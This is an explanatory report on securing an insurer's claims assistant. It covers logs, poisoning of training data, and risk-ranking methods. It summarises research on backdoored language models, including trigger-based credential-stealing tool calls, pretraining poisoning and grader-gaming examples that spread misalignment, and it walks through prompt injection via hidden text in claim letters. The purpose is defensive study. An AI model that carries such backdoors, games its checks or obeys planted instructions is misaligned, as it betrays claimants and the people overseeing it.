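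The law can require logs too. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

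The duties probably don't apply to the claims assistant. If they did, and the insurer kept complete conversations for six months, its log would grow to about 360,000 answers. But Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not necessarily complete conversations. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so keeping everything as a precaution is legally risky.

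Model providers face the same conflict. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because it considers this essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* explains that OpenAI offers zero retention with automated checks that look for suspicious patterns and produce a limited signal about the type of risk.

Under Anthropic's plan, the insurer's provider would hold about 60,000 of its answers at any time. OpenAI's approach exposes less but leaves less to investigate after an attack. It is hard to judge which approach protects customers better overall without figures on how many attacks each one catches.

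### How long to keep the text

If the logs are stolen, the number of answers exposed is the number logged per day times the number of days they are kept. At 2,000 answers a day, cutting retention from 90 days to 14 reduces the number exposed from 180,000 to 28,000, a drop of about 84%.

But suppose a fraudster's planted instructions cause the five wrong payments of €2,000 a day that neither the alarm nor the daily limit catches. The insurer discovers them in its monthly accounts after 30 days, when it has already made 150. If it deletes text after 14 days, it has full records for only 70. The bank can still list the other 80, worth €160,000 in total, but the insurer can no longer see which letters or instructions led the assistant to make them.

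The missing records are also the oldest, which are the most likely to show how the fraud began. If the insurer retains some answers longer than others, it can keep those records and still expose far fewer answers.

| Retention of full text (invented figures) | Answers exposed in a theft | Wrong payments with a full record on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days for everything | 180,000 | 150 of 150 |
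| 30 days for everything | 60,000 | 150 of 150 |
| 14 days for everything | 28,000 | 70 of 150 |
| 90 days for answers that led to a payment, 14 for the rest | 35,600 | 150 of 150 |

The last row assumes that 100 of the 2,000 daily answers lead to a payment. That policy exposes about 80% fewer answers than keeping everything for 90 days and loses no evidence of this fraud. Keeping everything for 30 days works only if the accounts are on time. If they are ten days late, the records of the first 50 wrong payments are gone.

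The insurer should probably treat refusals like payments, because a patient may complain months after the assistant helped refuse a claim. If there are 200 refusals a day, the total rises to 50,800. Refusals are also the answers most likely to contain medical details, so the harm from a theft would fall proportionally less than the number of answers kept. Whatever the schedule, someone needs the power to suspend deletion as soon as fraud is suspected.

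### Other ways to limit the damage

**Redaction** removes sensitive details before the insurer stores or sends the text. It works best on details with a fixed format, such as account numbers and access keys. According to Network Security Magazine, redaction filters miss sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. A diagnosis can appear in ordinary words, as in "she's back on the ward where they treated her last winter".

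If a filter misses one sensitive detail in 5% of 180,000 answers (invented figures), the log still contains 9,000 sensitive details. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If it replaces every account number with "[account]", an investigator can't see that 40 claimants were paid into the same account. Replacing each number with its own code word preserves the pattern and hides the numbers, as long as the insurer keeps the list of code words elsewhere.

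**References** replace the text of retrieved documents with the documents' numbers and versions. An entry could record the time, the clerk, the claim number, the documents used, the model version and the payment. The insurer could keep these entries for two years, which would help with frauds discovered long after the full text is gone. The entries are still sensitive, since a reference to "terms for psychiatric care" beside a claim number reveals something about the claimant.

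References also work only while the documents exist. If the insurer withdraws a false notice from its index and destroys every copy, the log entry points to nothing. The insurer would therefore have to keep withdrawn documents in a closed archive. It would also have to keep important answers, because running the model again may produce different wording.

**Separate keys** can encrypt different parts of the log, for example one key for each department and month. A thief who obtains one key can read only that part. Destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in backups. TechRadar describes the storage at 302.ai as unencrypted, and encryption might have limited the exposure there if the keys had been kept elsewhere. Encryption doesn't help if a thief takes over the account of an administrator who can search everything, and it doesn't protect text that other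 companies received in readable form.

**Zero-retention contracts** are worth having. IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, considers systems without abuse-monitoring logs generally more appropriate for sensitive information. But the Dragos experiment is direct evidence that such promises can fail once a request passes to another company, and a customer is unlikely to notice. Moore recommends running the model on one's own computers where possible, which is expensive, or using a major provider directly instead of accepting a router's default.

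The evidence for these measures is uneven. Dragos tested zero retention, while the argument for references and separate keys is based mainly on how they work. Not sending or recording a detail may be the strongest measure, because it doesn't depend on anyone else keeping a promise. For example, the assistant has to be told that a patient has had an operation, but it may not need her name.

### Who can change the log

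Attackers may target a log to steal the information in it or to alter it and cover up a fraud. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that a system has to protect the integrity of its logs, among other things, and recommend dividing duties so that no single insider controls everything. At the insurer, the assistant and the clerks should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The people who set payment limits should not administer the log.

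When an insurer uses a second model to search its logs for problems, that model also reads the claimant's letter in the log, including any instruction hidden in white type. If the second model can close alerts by itself, the hidden instruction might cause it to close the alert about the fraud.

### Signs that a log store is critical

The insurer should look closely at its log store if any of these is true:

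- It contains full conversations or retrieved documents with details that nobody can make secret again.
- Someone who can search it can read more than any clerk could through the assistant. To check, the insurer can sign in as a developer and search for "diagnosis".
- It contains passwords or keys that still work.
- Copies go to companies whose deletion the insurer can't check, or the insurer can't name every company that receives a request.
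- It is the only record of why the assistant paid or refused a claim, and the insurer deletes it before its usual checks would reveal a problem.
- People or programs whose actions it records can edit it.
- Nobody records who reads it, so a theft could go unnoticed.

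## Training and tuning data

The insurer can't easily delete what its model has learned. A correction that a clerk entered in March may still affect answers in December, long after the insurer has deleted the log of that conversation. The insurer therefore needs to know who can add training examples and whether anyone would notice a bad one.

### From base model to release

A deployed model has usually gone through several stages of training and checking at different organisations. In the invented example, the insurer starts with a base model that another company trained. It tunes the model on a public dataset of medical billing questions and its own clerks' corrections, tests the result and puts it into service.

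| Stage | Who can change it | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its maker, and anyone whose web pages the maker collects | Perhaps the maker |
| Outside dataset | Its publisher | Nobody, unless the insurer compares each new copy with the last |
| Corrections | 400 clerks, and anyone with a clerk's password | Nobody, unless someone reads them |
| Ratings | Clerks, who mark answers as good or bad | An analyst who watches the averages, if the change is large |
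| Tuning job | Two engineers, and the authors of the software they install | The engineers, if the job fails |
| Evaluation | The team that writes the test questions | Anyone who compares the questions with last month's |
| Release | The engineer who switches clerks to the new model | Clerks, if the answers look odd |

Corrections come from more people than any other part of the data, but the fewest people read them. Ratings are also easy to overlook because they contain no text that might look suspicious to a reviewer, yet they influence which answers training favours. The engineers who run the tuning job shouldn't also control the evaluation, since someone who can change both the examples and the test can hide the examples' effect on the model.

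### Four kinds of damage

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters or weights, so that its output becomes more like the training examples. The procedure treats a malicious example the same way as an honest one. Bad or careless examples can do four kinds of damage.

| Damage | Invented example | Would an accuracy test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality | The model gets worse at adding up physiotherapy sessions | Yes, if the test covers that task |
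| Weakened safeguards | The model stops declining requests for a neighbour's records | Only if the test includes such requests |
| Backdoor | The model approves any claim containing a certain odd phrase | Almost never |
| Memorised private data | The model puts one claimant's diagnosis in another's letter | No |

The first two often happen without an attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Its score on a set of easy multiple-choice science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it had stopped answering with an option's letter. It also refused 29% of a set of harmless questions that sounded harmful, up from 6%. Tuning can also make a model less cautious, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend repeating the same safety tests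 after every round.

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a rare phrase, a name or an ordinary detail of the request. An attacker creates a backdoor by supplying training examples in which the trigger always comes with the unwanted response. The model learns from the rest of the training data to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

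Memorised data is a privacy problem even when every example is correct. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report that models are most likely to reproduce sequences that are rare, duplicated or over-represented in their training data. The details of a claimant with an unusual illness and 15 corrected answers fit that description well. The access filter can't protect the diagnosis, because the filter checks documents and the diagnosis is now in the model's weights. Deleting the corrections doesn't remove it either. The insurer would have to return to a model from before that tuning job and tune it again without the corrections.

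### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test measures an average over typical requests, and a well-made trigger hardly ever occurs in those. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, but always wrong when a phrase appears that occurs in one claim out of 10,000. Its accuracy is then:

0.9999 × 98% + 0.0001 × 0% = 97.99%

No practical test could detect that difference. A test on 1,000 past claims would probably not include the phrase at all.

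A poisoned model may even score higher on the test, which would lead an insurer relying on that test to choose the model with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tuned Llama with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. It complied with 96% of the requests that included the trigger. It scored 75% on the easy science questions, against 50% for the model tuned without poison, perhaps because the poisoned model's training examples were more varied.

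Backdoors with more serious effects can be just as hard to detect. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tuned two small models that act as agents. In at least 99.6% of cases where a trigger was present, the agents did what the user asked but also made a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. Their replies never mentioned the call. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored about the same as the original. The poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about six points lower than the original, but ordinary tuning can cause a similar drop.

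An attacker may not need access to the tuning data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents only in a model's pretraining data, where they made up 0.1% of the text, then used clean data to train the model as an agent. The largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests that contained the more effective of two kinds of trigger. Poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

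### A fixed number or a fixed share?

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published evidence that poisoning does not require a fixed share of the training data. If it did, size would protect large datasets, because even 0.1% of an enormous collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

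With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked on the largest model with less than a twentieth of the share.

This is strong evidence for that behaviour, but gibberish is simple to teach. A fraudster would gain nothing from it, and clerks would report it the same day. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also didn't show that such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, further training aimed at that behaviour removed it almost completely.

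Hu and colleagues' results suggest that more harmful behaviour requires more poisoned data. Their 0.1% was 100 million tokens (pieces of words), about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. But with 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the number in the 250 documents, their largest model still ran the command at least occasionally.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were much more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a subtler attack that uses comments in public discussions to make a model prefer one named thing over another. After later tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. These results may be compatible, since ordinary tuning could change a general preference without changing a rule that depends on a trigger absent from the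 tuning data.

### The same question for tuning

Tuning data matters more to the insurer than training data, because its own staff supply the tuning examples. Several experiments have measured how many poisoned examples it takes to compromise a model.

| Work | Behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German after a trigger | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
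| *Token-Level Generalization* | An attacker's chosen response to a trigger | 23 for a small model, at most 15 for a larger one | About 550 |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answering in German, learned from lists of numbers | About 500 | About 100,000 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | An extra, harmful tool call | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more | Up to about 6,400 |

The second row comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which is about small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. The third comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

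Pallakonda and colleagues provide the best independent test of the fixed-number claim for tuning. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data, and grouping the runs by the share of poisoned data revealed no steady trend. The results confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but also rule out 250, or any other figure, as a general threshold.

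The number of examples needed varies more than thirtyfold between the rows, and differences in the behaviour are only one reason. Souly and colleagues found that the same behaviour took 20 examples or 90, depending on how strongly each example was allowed to change the model. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) focuses on cases where the choice of examples can affect success even when their number stays the same. Success also depends on chance. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random starting point produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time.

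Ratings may follow a different rule. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons between answers did not create a backdoor that worked on all requests.

### Clean examples that strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean examples make poisoned ones effective, although one might expect clean examples to dilute the poison or make no difference.

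Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

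Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all share two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Training on them alone ties the German to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how much of the behaviour carries over:

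L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's tendency to stay as it was. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With these values, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. They chose the values for illustration, so the good fit is not evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work alone, as happened with one model.

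Checking data in batches can therefore miss a backdoor. If the insurer suspected one clerk, an engineer might tune a test model on that clerk's corrections and find nothing wrong. The check has to use the whole mixture, because the other clerks' corrections have the same form and could supply the contrast that makes the backdoor work. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and data they had constructed, so it is not known how often this happens in ordinary tuning.

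### Narrow examples with broad effects

Tuning a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier research in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names, and then adopted a 19th-century persona on unrelated topics, though nobody had trained it to do so.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on honest answers mixed with examples of an assistant gaming the success criterion on small tasks, such as writing a poem. The cheating examples included a standing instruction that passing the grading script was the model's only goal. The researchers then asked the model general questions. Under that instruction, a second model judged 15.7% of the answers misaligned, meaning at odds with what people want from an assistant, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.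 Under a normal instruction the rate was 4.5%, so a test without the unusual instruction would have missed the effect. In another experiment, tuning on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on prompts of every kind.

An insurer could create similar examples by accident. Managers might reward clerks for closing claims quickly, and clerks might then "correct" the model's careful answers into short refusals. A model tuned on those corrections would probably learn to refuse more physiotherapy claims. It might also become less helpful to claimants in other ways, though nobody has tested that with claims data. After each tuning job, the insurer should test the model on some tasks that the corrections don't cover.

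### What 62 examples could do

In this example, where all figures are invented, the insurer's 400 clerks supply 5,000 corrections a month, an average of 12.5 each. If an attacker controls five clerks' accounts and submits corrections at the normal rate, the attacker poisons about 62 of the month's examples, or 1.25%.

The small percentage is no comfort, because the number matters more than the share. For a simple behaviour, 62 lies within the range of 50 to 90 that worked in Souly and colleagues' tests. They also fitted a formula to those results, where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

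success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

The formula predicts 99% success with 62 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 and 98% with the same number in a set of 100,000, so a larger set gives little protection. The formula is only rough, since it predicts 80% success from about 34 examples in a set of 5,000, and the actual runs needed more.

For a complicated behaviour, 62 looks far too few. Pallakonda and colleagues never got a reliable backdoor with fewer than 750, and Clarke and colleagues' formula would give only about 4% for 62. Writing "covered" whenever a letter contains a certain phrase seems closer to the simple behaviours, while adding a secret payment to an ordinary request seems closer to the complicated one. The studies used different models, data and training settings, so they don't establish where the insurer's model would fall.

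The figure of 62 also assumes that the attacker submits corrections at an average clerk's rate for one month. At that rate, the five accounts would reach 1,000 corrections in 16 months if the insurer kept old corrections in the set. Without a limit on corrections, they could submit 200 each and reach 1,000 at once.

None of this research estimates how likely someone is to take over five accounts. Honest mistakes may be more common, and five clerks who misread the same rule could also supply dozens of wrong examples.

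The insurer could get its own figure by running a harmless trial on a test copy. It could add 62 examples in which a made-up clinic's name leads to a particular closing phrase, tune the copy as usual and count how often the phrase appears. Several runs would be better than one because chance affects the result considerably.

### Models, datasets and packages from outside

The insurer adds its own examples to other people's work. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced the components of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 42.8% of the models relied on other models. A developer who picks one of these may therefore inherit the training data of several earlier models without knowing who made them.

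Datasets were the hardest part to trace. Only 308 of the applications directly named their datasets, while 2,008 named their models. Software packages were easier to trace because developers usually list them in a file. Ma and colleagues collected 1,229 known problems with packages and only 18 with datasets. Public databases record flaws in packages, but there is no equivalent for datasets, so the researchers had to search user discussions. The lower count therefore doesn't show that datasets are safer.

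A tampered dataset changes what the model learns. A tampered model may already contain a backdoor, as in Pallakonda and colleagues' work, where the attacker is the model's publisher. A tampered software package can run an attacker's code on the insurer's computers during the tuning job, and that code can access all the corrections. Some model files can also run an attacker's code, because loading them executes instructions stored in the file.

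Such attacks are no longer only theoretical. Ma and colleagues list among recent incidents a 2025 report that malicious models on public sharing sites had got past security scans. They describe a threat to applications built on those models but don't report a confirmed loss. The incident is still a good reason not to treat a passed scan as proof that a file is safe.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it is good for | What it misses |
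|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Finding and removing everything from one source | Bad examples from a trusted source |
| Limits per contributor | Stopping one account from flooding the set | Several accounts that behave normally |
| Held-out tests | Quality and safeguards | Unknown triggers |
| Staged release | Faults that clerks can see | A backdoor nobody has triggered yet |
| Rollback | Returning quickly to an earlier model | Harm already done, and older poison |

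**Provenance records** state where each example came from, who changed it and which model versions it went into. Without them, the insurer couldn't remove the five accounts' examples after discovering the theft, though the records don't prevent poisoning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend signing datasets and model files so that software can detect later changes, but this doesn't detect poisoning that happened before signing.

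The record has to include each clerk's name, but the training text probably doesn't. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source before mixing data, because such a feature could become a trigger, though they haven't tested this.

**Limits per contributor** take little effort to set up. With a cap of 20 corrections a month, five accounts could supply at most 100 examples instead of 1,000. But holding five accounts to 25 examples in total would require a cap of five each, which would leave the insurer with at most 2,000 of its 5,000 corrections. A cap also doesn't protect against an outside dataset that contributes thousands of examples at once.

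Reading a sample is of limited help. Someone who reads 100 of the 5,000 corrections at random has a 28% chance of seeing none of the 62. Even a reader who sees one may find nothing wrong with it, just as a reader would have found no German in the lists of numbers. The time would be better spent looking for unusual phrases that several contributors share, and having a second clerk confirm corrections that change a decision.

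**Held-out tests** use questions that never appear in training and that contributors can't see. They should cover safeguards and unrelated tasks as well as accuracy. To check for memorised data, the insurer can plant canaries in the tuning data and see whether the tuned model reproduces them. Canaries are invented secrets, such as a false claimant with a false account number. Backdoors are harder to test for because testers don't know the trigger, but they can try rare phrases, names and dates.

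**Staged release** gives the new model to, say, 20 clerks for a week before the other 380 get it. This would reveal a model that has started refusing everything, but an attacker with a backdoor can wait for the full release before using it.

**Rollback** works only if the insurer has kept the earlier models and the exact data for each. If the attacker took over the accounts in March and the insurer finds out in June, the May model could be poisoned too. The safest course is to return to February's model and repeat the later tuning without the suspect examples. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list blocking a rollback as something a malicious insider could do, so the people who release models shouldn't be able to delete the old ones.

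Evidence is mixed on whether training a poisoned model on more clean data removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated one backdoor with 100,000 clean examples, but in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) further clean tuning reduced an attack's success only from 81% to 80%, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three rounds of clean training. An insurer that doesn't know the trigger also has no reliable way to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

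Controls outside the model are useful because they don't depend on finding the poison. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each tool call before it runs. It caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, which would mean about ten false alarms a day across the claims assistant's 600 requests. But all the harmful calls were the same, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others. The €50,000 daily payment limit would hold whatever the model had learned, but it wouldn't help a patient whose valid claim the model had learned to refuse.

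### Signs that a pipeline is critical

The insurer should look closely at its training and tuning pipeline if any of these is true:

- Examples go from users or staff into training without a second person confirming those that change a decision.
- One account, or one outside dataset, can supply as many examples as it likes.
- Nobody can list every example that went into the current model and who supplied it. To check, the insurer can pick a clerk and ask for all of that clerk's corrections and the model versions they affected.
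- The tuned model can trigger payments or release records, or its answers decide claims that nobody looks at again.
- The examples contain names, diagnoses or passwords.
- The only test before release is average accuracy, or the people who run the tuning job also choose the test.
- The insurer can't return to a model from before the suspected change, or has never tried.

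## Ranking the components

The insurer could find warning signs in every part of its claims assistant, from the clerks' screen to the tuning pipeline. It can't fix everything at once, so it needs to rank the parts rather than label them all critical. Engineers commonly do this with failure mode tables, attack trees or fault trees. All of these can give a misleading order, so the insurer needs to know how each method calculates its ranking before relying on it.

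### Failure mode tables

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual components and works up, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. FMEA tables list each way a component can fail, with its causes, effects and possible remedies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the tables to failures that matter more in AI, such as a change in the document collection that directly affects the answers. The paper also covers human factors such as automation bias and unclear escalation paths.

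To rank the failures, the analyst rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that nobody could detect the failure in advance. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number. Here are two rows for the claims assistant, with invented ratings.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
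| The assistant emails a medical file to a stranger | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Letters to claimants misspell the clinic's name | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |

The misspelled letters rank first because they are common and nobody checks for them. When the scores are multiplied, this outweighs their low severity.

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains why this happens. The ratings are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products, so very different problems often tie. In one of Wheeler's examples from the car industry, a dangerous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in a car's fit and finish both score 360. Both affect about one car in three, and the cosmetic flaw scores as high as the dangerous one because nobody can detect it at the design stage.

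The same small change in a rating can also have very different effects on the RPN, which is one reason *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed". Raising occurrence from 3 to 4 adds 100 points if severity and detection are both 10, but only 4 points if both are 2.

The detection rating needs particular care at the insurer because an untested assumption about the reviewers can more than double the score. Suppose an analyst rates wrongful payments 8 for severity and 4 for occurrence. If she assumes that the approval step works and rates detection 3, the product is 96. If reviewers catch only 20% of harmful requests, a detection rating of 8 would be fairer, and the product would be 256.

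The car industry has since moved away from ranking failures by risk priority number. AIAG (2019), an American car industry association, announced that its new handbook, written with its German counterpart, replaces these numbers with "Action Priority" tables. According to an article in Quality Digest, the tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The article also notes that the old method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, so engineers who followed that rule would not have put the misspelled letters first.

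Wheeler suggests writing the ratings side by side instead of multiplying them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the emailed file might be rated 5, 1 and 3, which gives the code 513, and the misspelled letters 1, 5 and 4, which gives 154. Sorting by the code puts severity first and uses the other ratings only to break ties.

This method also has a weakness. In the comments under Wheeler's article, a reader asks whether a failure coded 811 is really a higher risk than one coded 799. The first is slightly more severe but rare and easy to detect, while the second is very common and very hard to detect. Most people would want to fix 799 first. Another reader sorts failures into three broad classes of severity and uses the product only to rank them within each class. That seems a sensible compromise, because it separates spelling mistakes from failures involving medical files without treating a one-point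 difference in severity as decisive.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a similar method for AI agents. The method multiplies severity, probability and exposure to sort the failures that monitoring finds, but a person reviews any failure in the two most severe categories.

### Starting from the organisation's goals

A failure mode table can rank failures within a component well and still miss why the component matters to the organisation. Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018), in *Criticality Analysis Process Model*, work in the other direction. Their report for NIST, the US government's standards institute, has five steps:

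1. Agree on a procedure, so that different teams rate things in the same way.
2. List the organisation's goals and find the activities they depend on. For the insurer, one such activity is deciding and paying claims.
3. Find the systems those activities depend on, such as the claims assistant.
4. Find the components those systems depend on, such as the search index.
5. Go back up from the components to the goals and correct the ratings.

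In steps 2 to 4, the analyst considers five operating states. For the payment tool they could look like this:

| State | What the payment tool does (invented) |
|---|---|
| Not operating | Pays nobody, so clerks pay by hand |
| Impaired | Pays late, or without checking the account |
| Normal | Pays about 12 valid claims an hour |
| Increased | Makes 30 payments an hour |
| Unintended | Pays the claim and also sets up a weekly payment |

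The last two rows are the most useful because people who think of failure only as a breakdown tend to leave them out. The payment tool does little harm when it stops but much more when it works too fast.

For the final step, Paulsen and colleagues recommend looking for components that several systems share and components that come from a single supplier. These are hard to spot when working from the top down. Suppose the insurer uses a second model to check the assistant's payments. If the same company supplies both models, one bad update could affect both.

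They also give some practical rules for the ratings. A component generally shouldn't rank above the most critical system it supports. Only a reasonably small number of components should get a high score. A vital component without any protective controls may need a higher rating. When a supplier won't provide enough information, the buyer can assume the component is critical and protect it accordingly. This would apply to the insurer's model provider, which can replace the model without explaining what changed.

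The method depends heavily on how the organisation states its goals. If the insurer writes only "settle claims quickly and cheaply", the log store will rank near the bottom, because the insurer can settle claims without it. Paulsen and colleagues tell analysts to consider safety, security and privacy, but the simplest safeguard is to write the losses to avoid into the goals, stating that no patient should be harmed by a wrongful refusal, no money should go to the wrong person and no medical information should reach strangers.

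The rule that a component can't rank higher than its system could also make some ratings too low. If the insurer classed the assistant as an office convenience, the rule would limit the rating of a log containing 180,000 answers. One of the paper's suggested scoring schemes ranks components by how many bad scenarios affect them. That would repeat the problem of the misspelled letters, since ten minor scenarios would outweigh one disaster.

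### Attack trees with scores

Neither method so far deals with an attacker who needs several steps. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks a harmful goal into the steps that reach it, joined by AND where the attacker needs every step and by OR where any one will do. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, drew such trees for a hospital assistant and scored each step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. The score, called exploitability, measures how easy a step is:

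E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | Question | Values in the CVSS standard |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, down to physical contact 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Does the attack need special conditions? | No 0.77, yes 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
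| UI, user interaction | Must someone else do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

The easiest possible step scores 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the values for each step from the ratings of a published software flaw that needs similar access. Where no flaw matched, they adapted the ratings of the closest one.

They then combine the scores. Where options are joined by OR, they take the highest score, because an attacker will choose the easiest option. Where steps are joined by AND, they take the lowest, because the hardest step decides whether the attack works.

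The worked example is a prompt injection that changes medical advice. The attacker first needs a way to get text to the model, and any of five would work.

| Way in | Score at first | Score after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | 0.90 |

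The highest score is 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. The researchers compared four ways to defend it:

| Defence | Ways in | Injection | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Guardrails on the model's input only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
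| Harden all five and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Hardening a single entry point helps only if it is the easiest one. If the hospital protected logins but not computers, the path's score would stay at 3.89. Once it protects the computers, stolen logins and malicious users tie at 2.84, so it has to address both to lower the score further. Guardrails lower the score here more than hardening any single entry point does, and Nagaraja and Bahsi rate most of them as cheap. In another of their examples, where the attack targets the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, controls on the attack step alone lowered the score to 1.62, the same as hardening every entry point.

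#### Why the scores do not rank the paths

The researchers calculate a path's overall score by adding its impact score to its exploitability score. Anyone on the network can exploit most of the paths without special conditions, special access or a user's help, so these paths score 3.89 for exploitability. Each goal has one serious type of impact, which scores 3.60. The sum is 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Of the 15 paths they scored, 13 got 7.5.

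This also means that manipulated medical treatment and blocked access to records get the same impact score. An insurer that used the same method would give the same score to a wrongful payment of €20 and one of €2,000. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that the scores cluster and warn against treating equal scores as equal risks. They recommend looking at how much a defence lowers the score and where the weakness is in the tree.

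Even the changes in score should be interpreted cautiously. An approval step changes the user interaction factor from 0.85 to 0.62, because the attack now needs a person to click. This lowers the step's score by 27%, whether the reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests or approves everything. The scores can also understate the benefit of an approval step. In the last row of the table, it doesn't change the path's score because the ways in already score 1.62, but a careful reviewer would still stop many attacks.

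The insurer can see both problems in a small tree of its own, with invented ratings. An attacker can get planted text to the assistant through a claimant's letter (3.89), through a false notice added with a clerk's stolen password (2.84) or by hacking the scanning service (2.22). The model then acts on it (3.89). Securing the passwords and the scanning service leaves the path at 3.89, because the attacker can still use the letter. Adding an approval step lowers it to 2.84, even if the clerks approve everything. A daily payment limit of €50,000 doesn't change the score, because it reduces the damage, not the attacker's chance of success.

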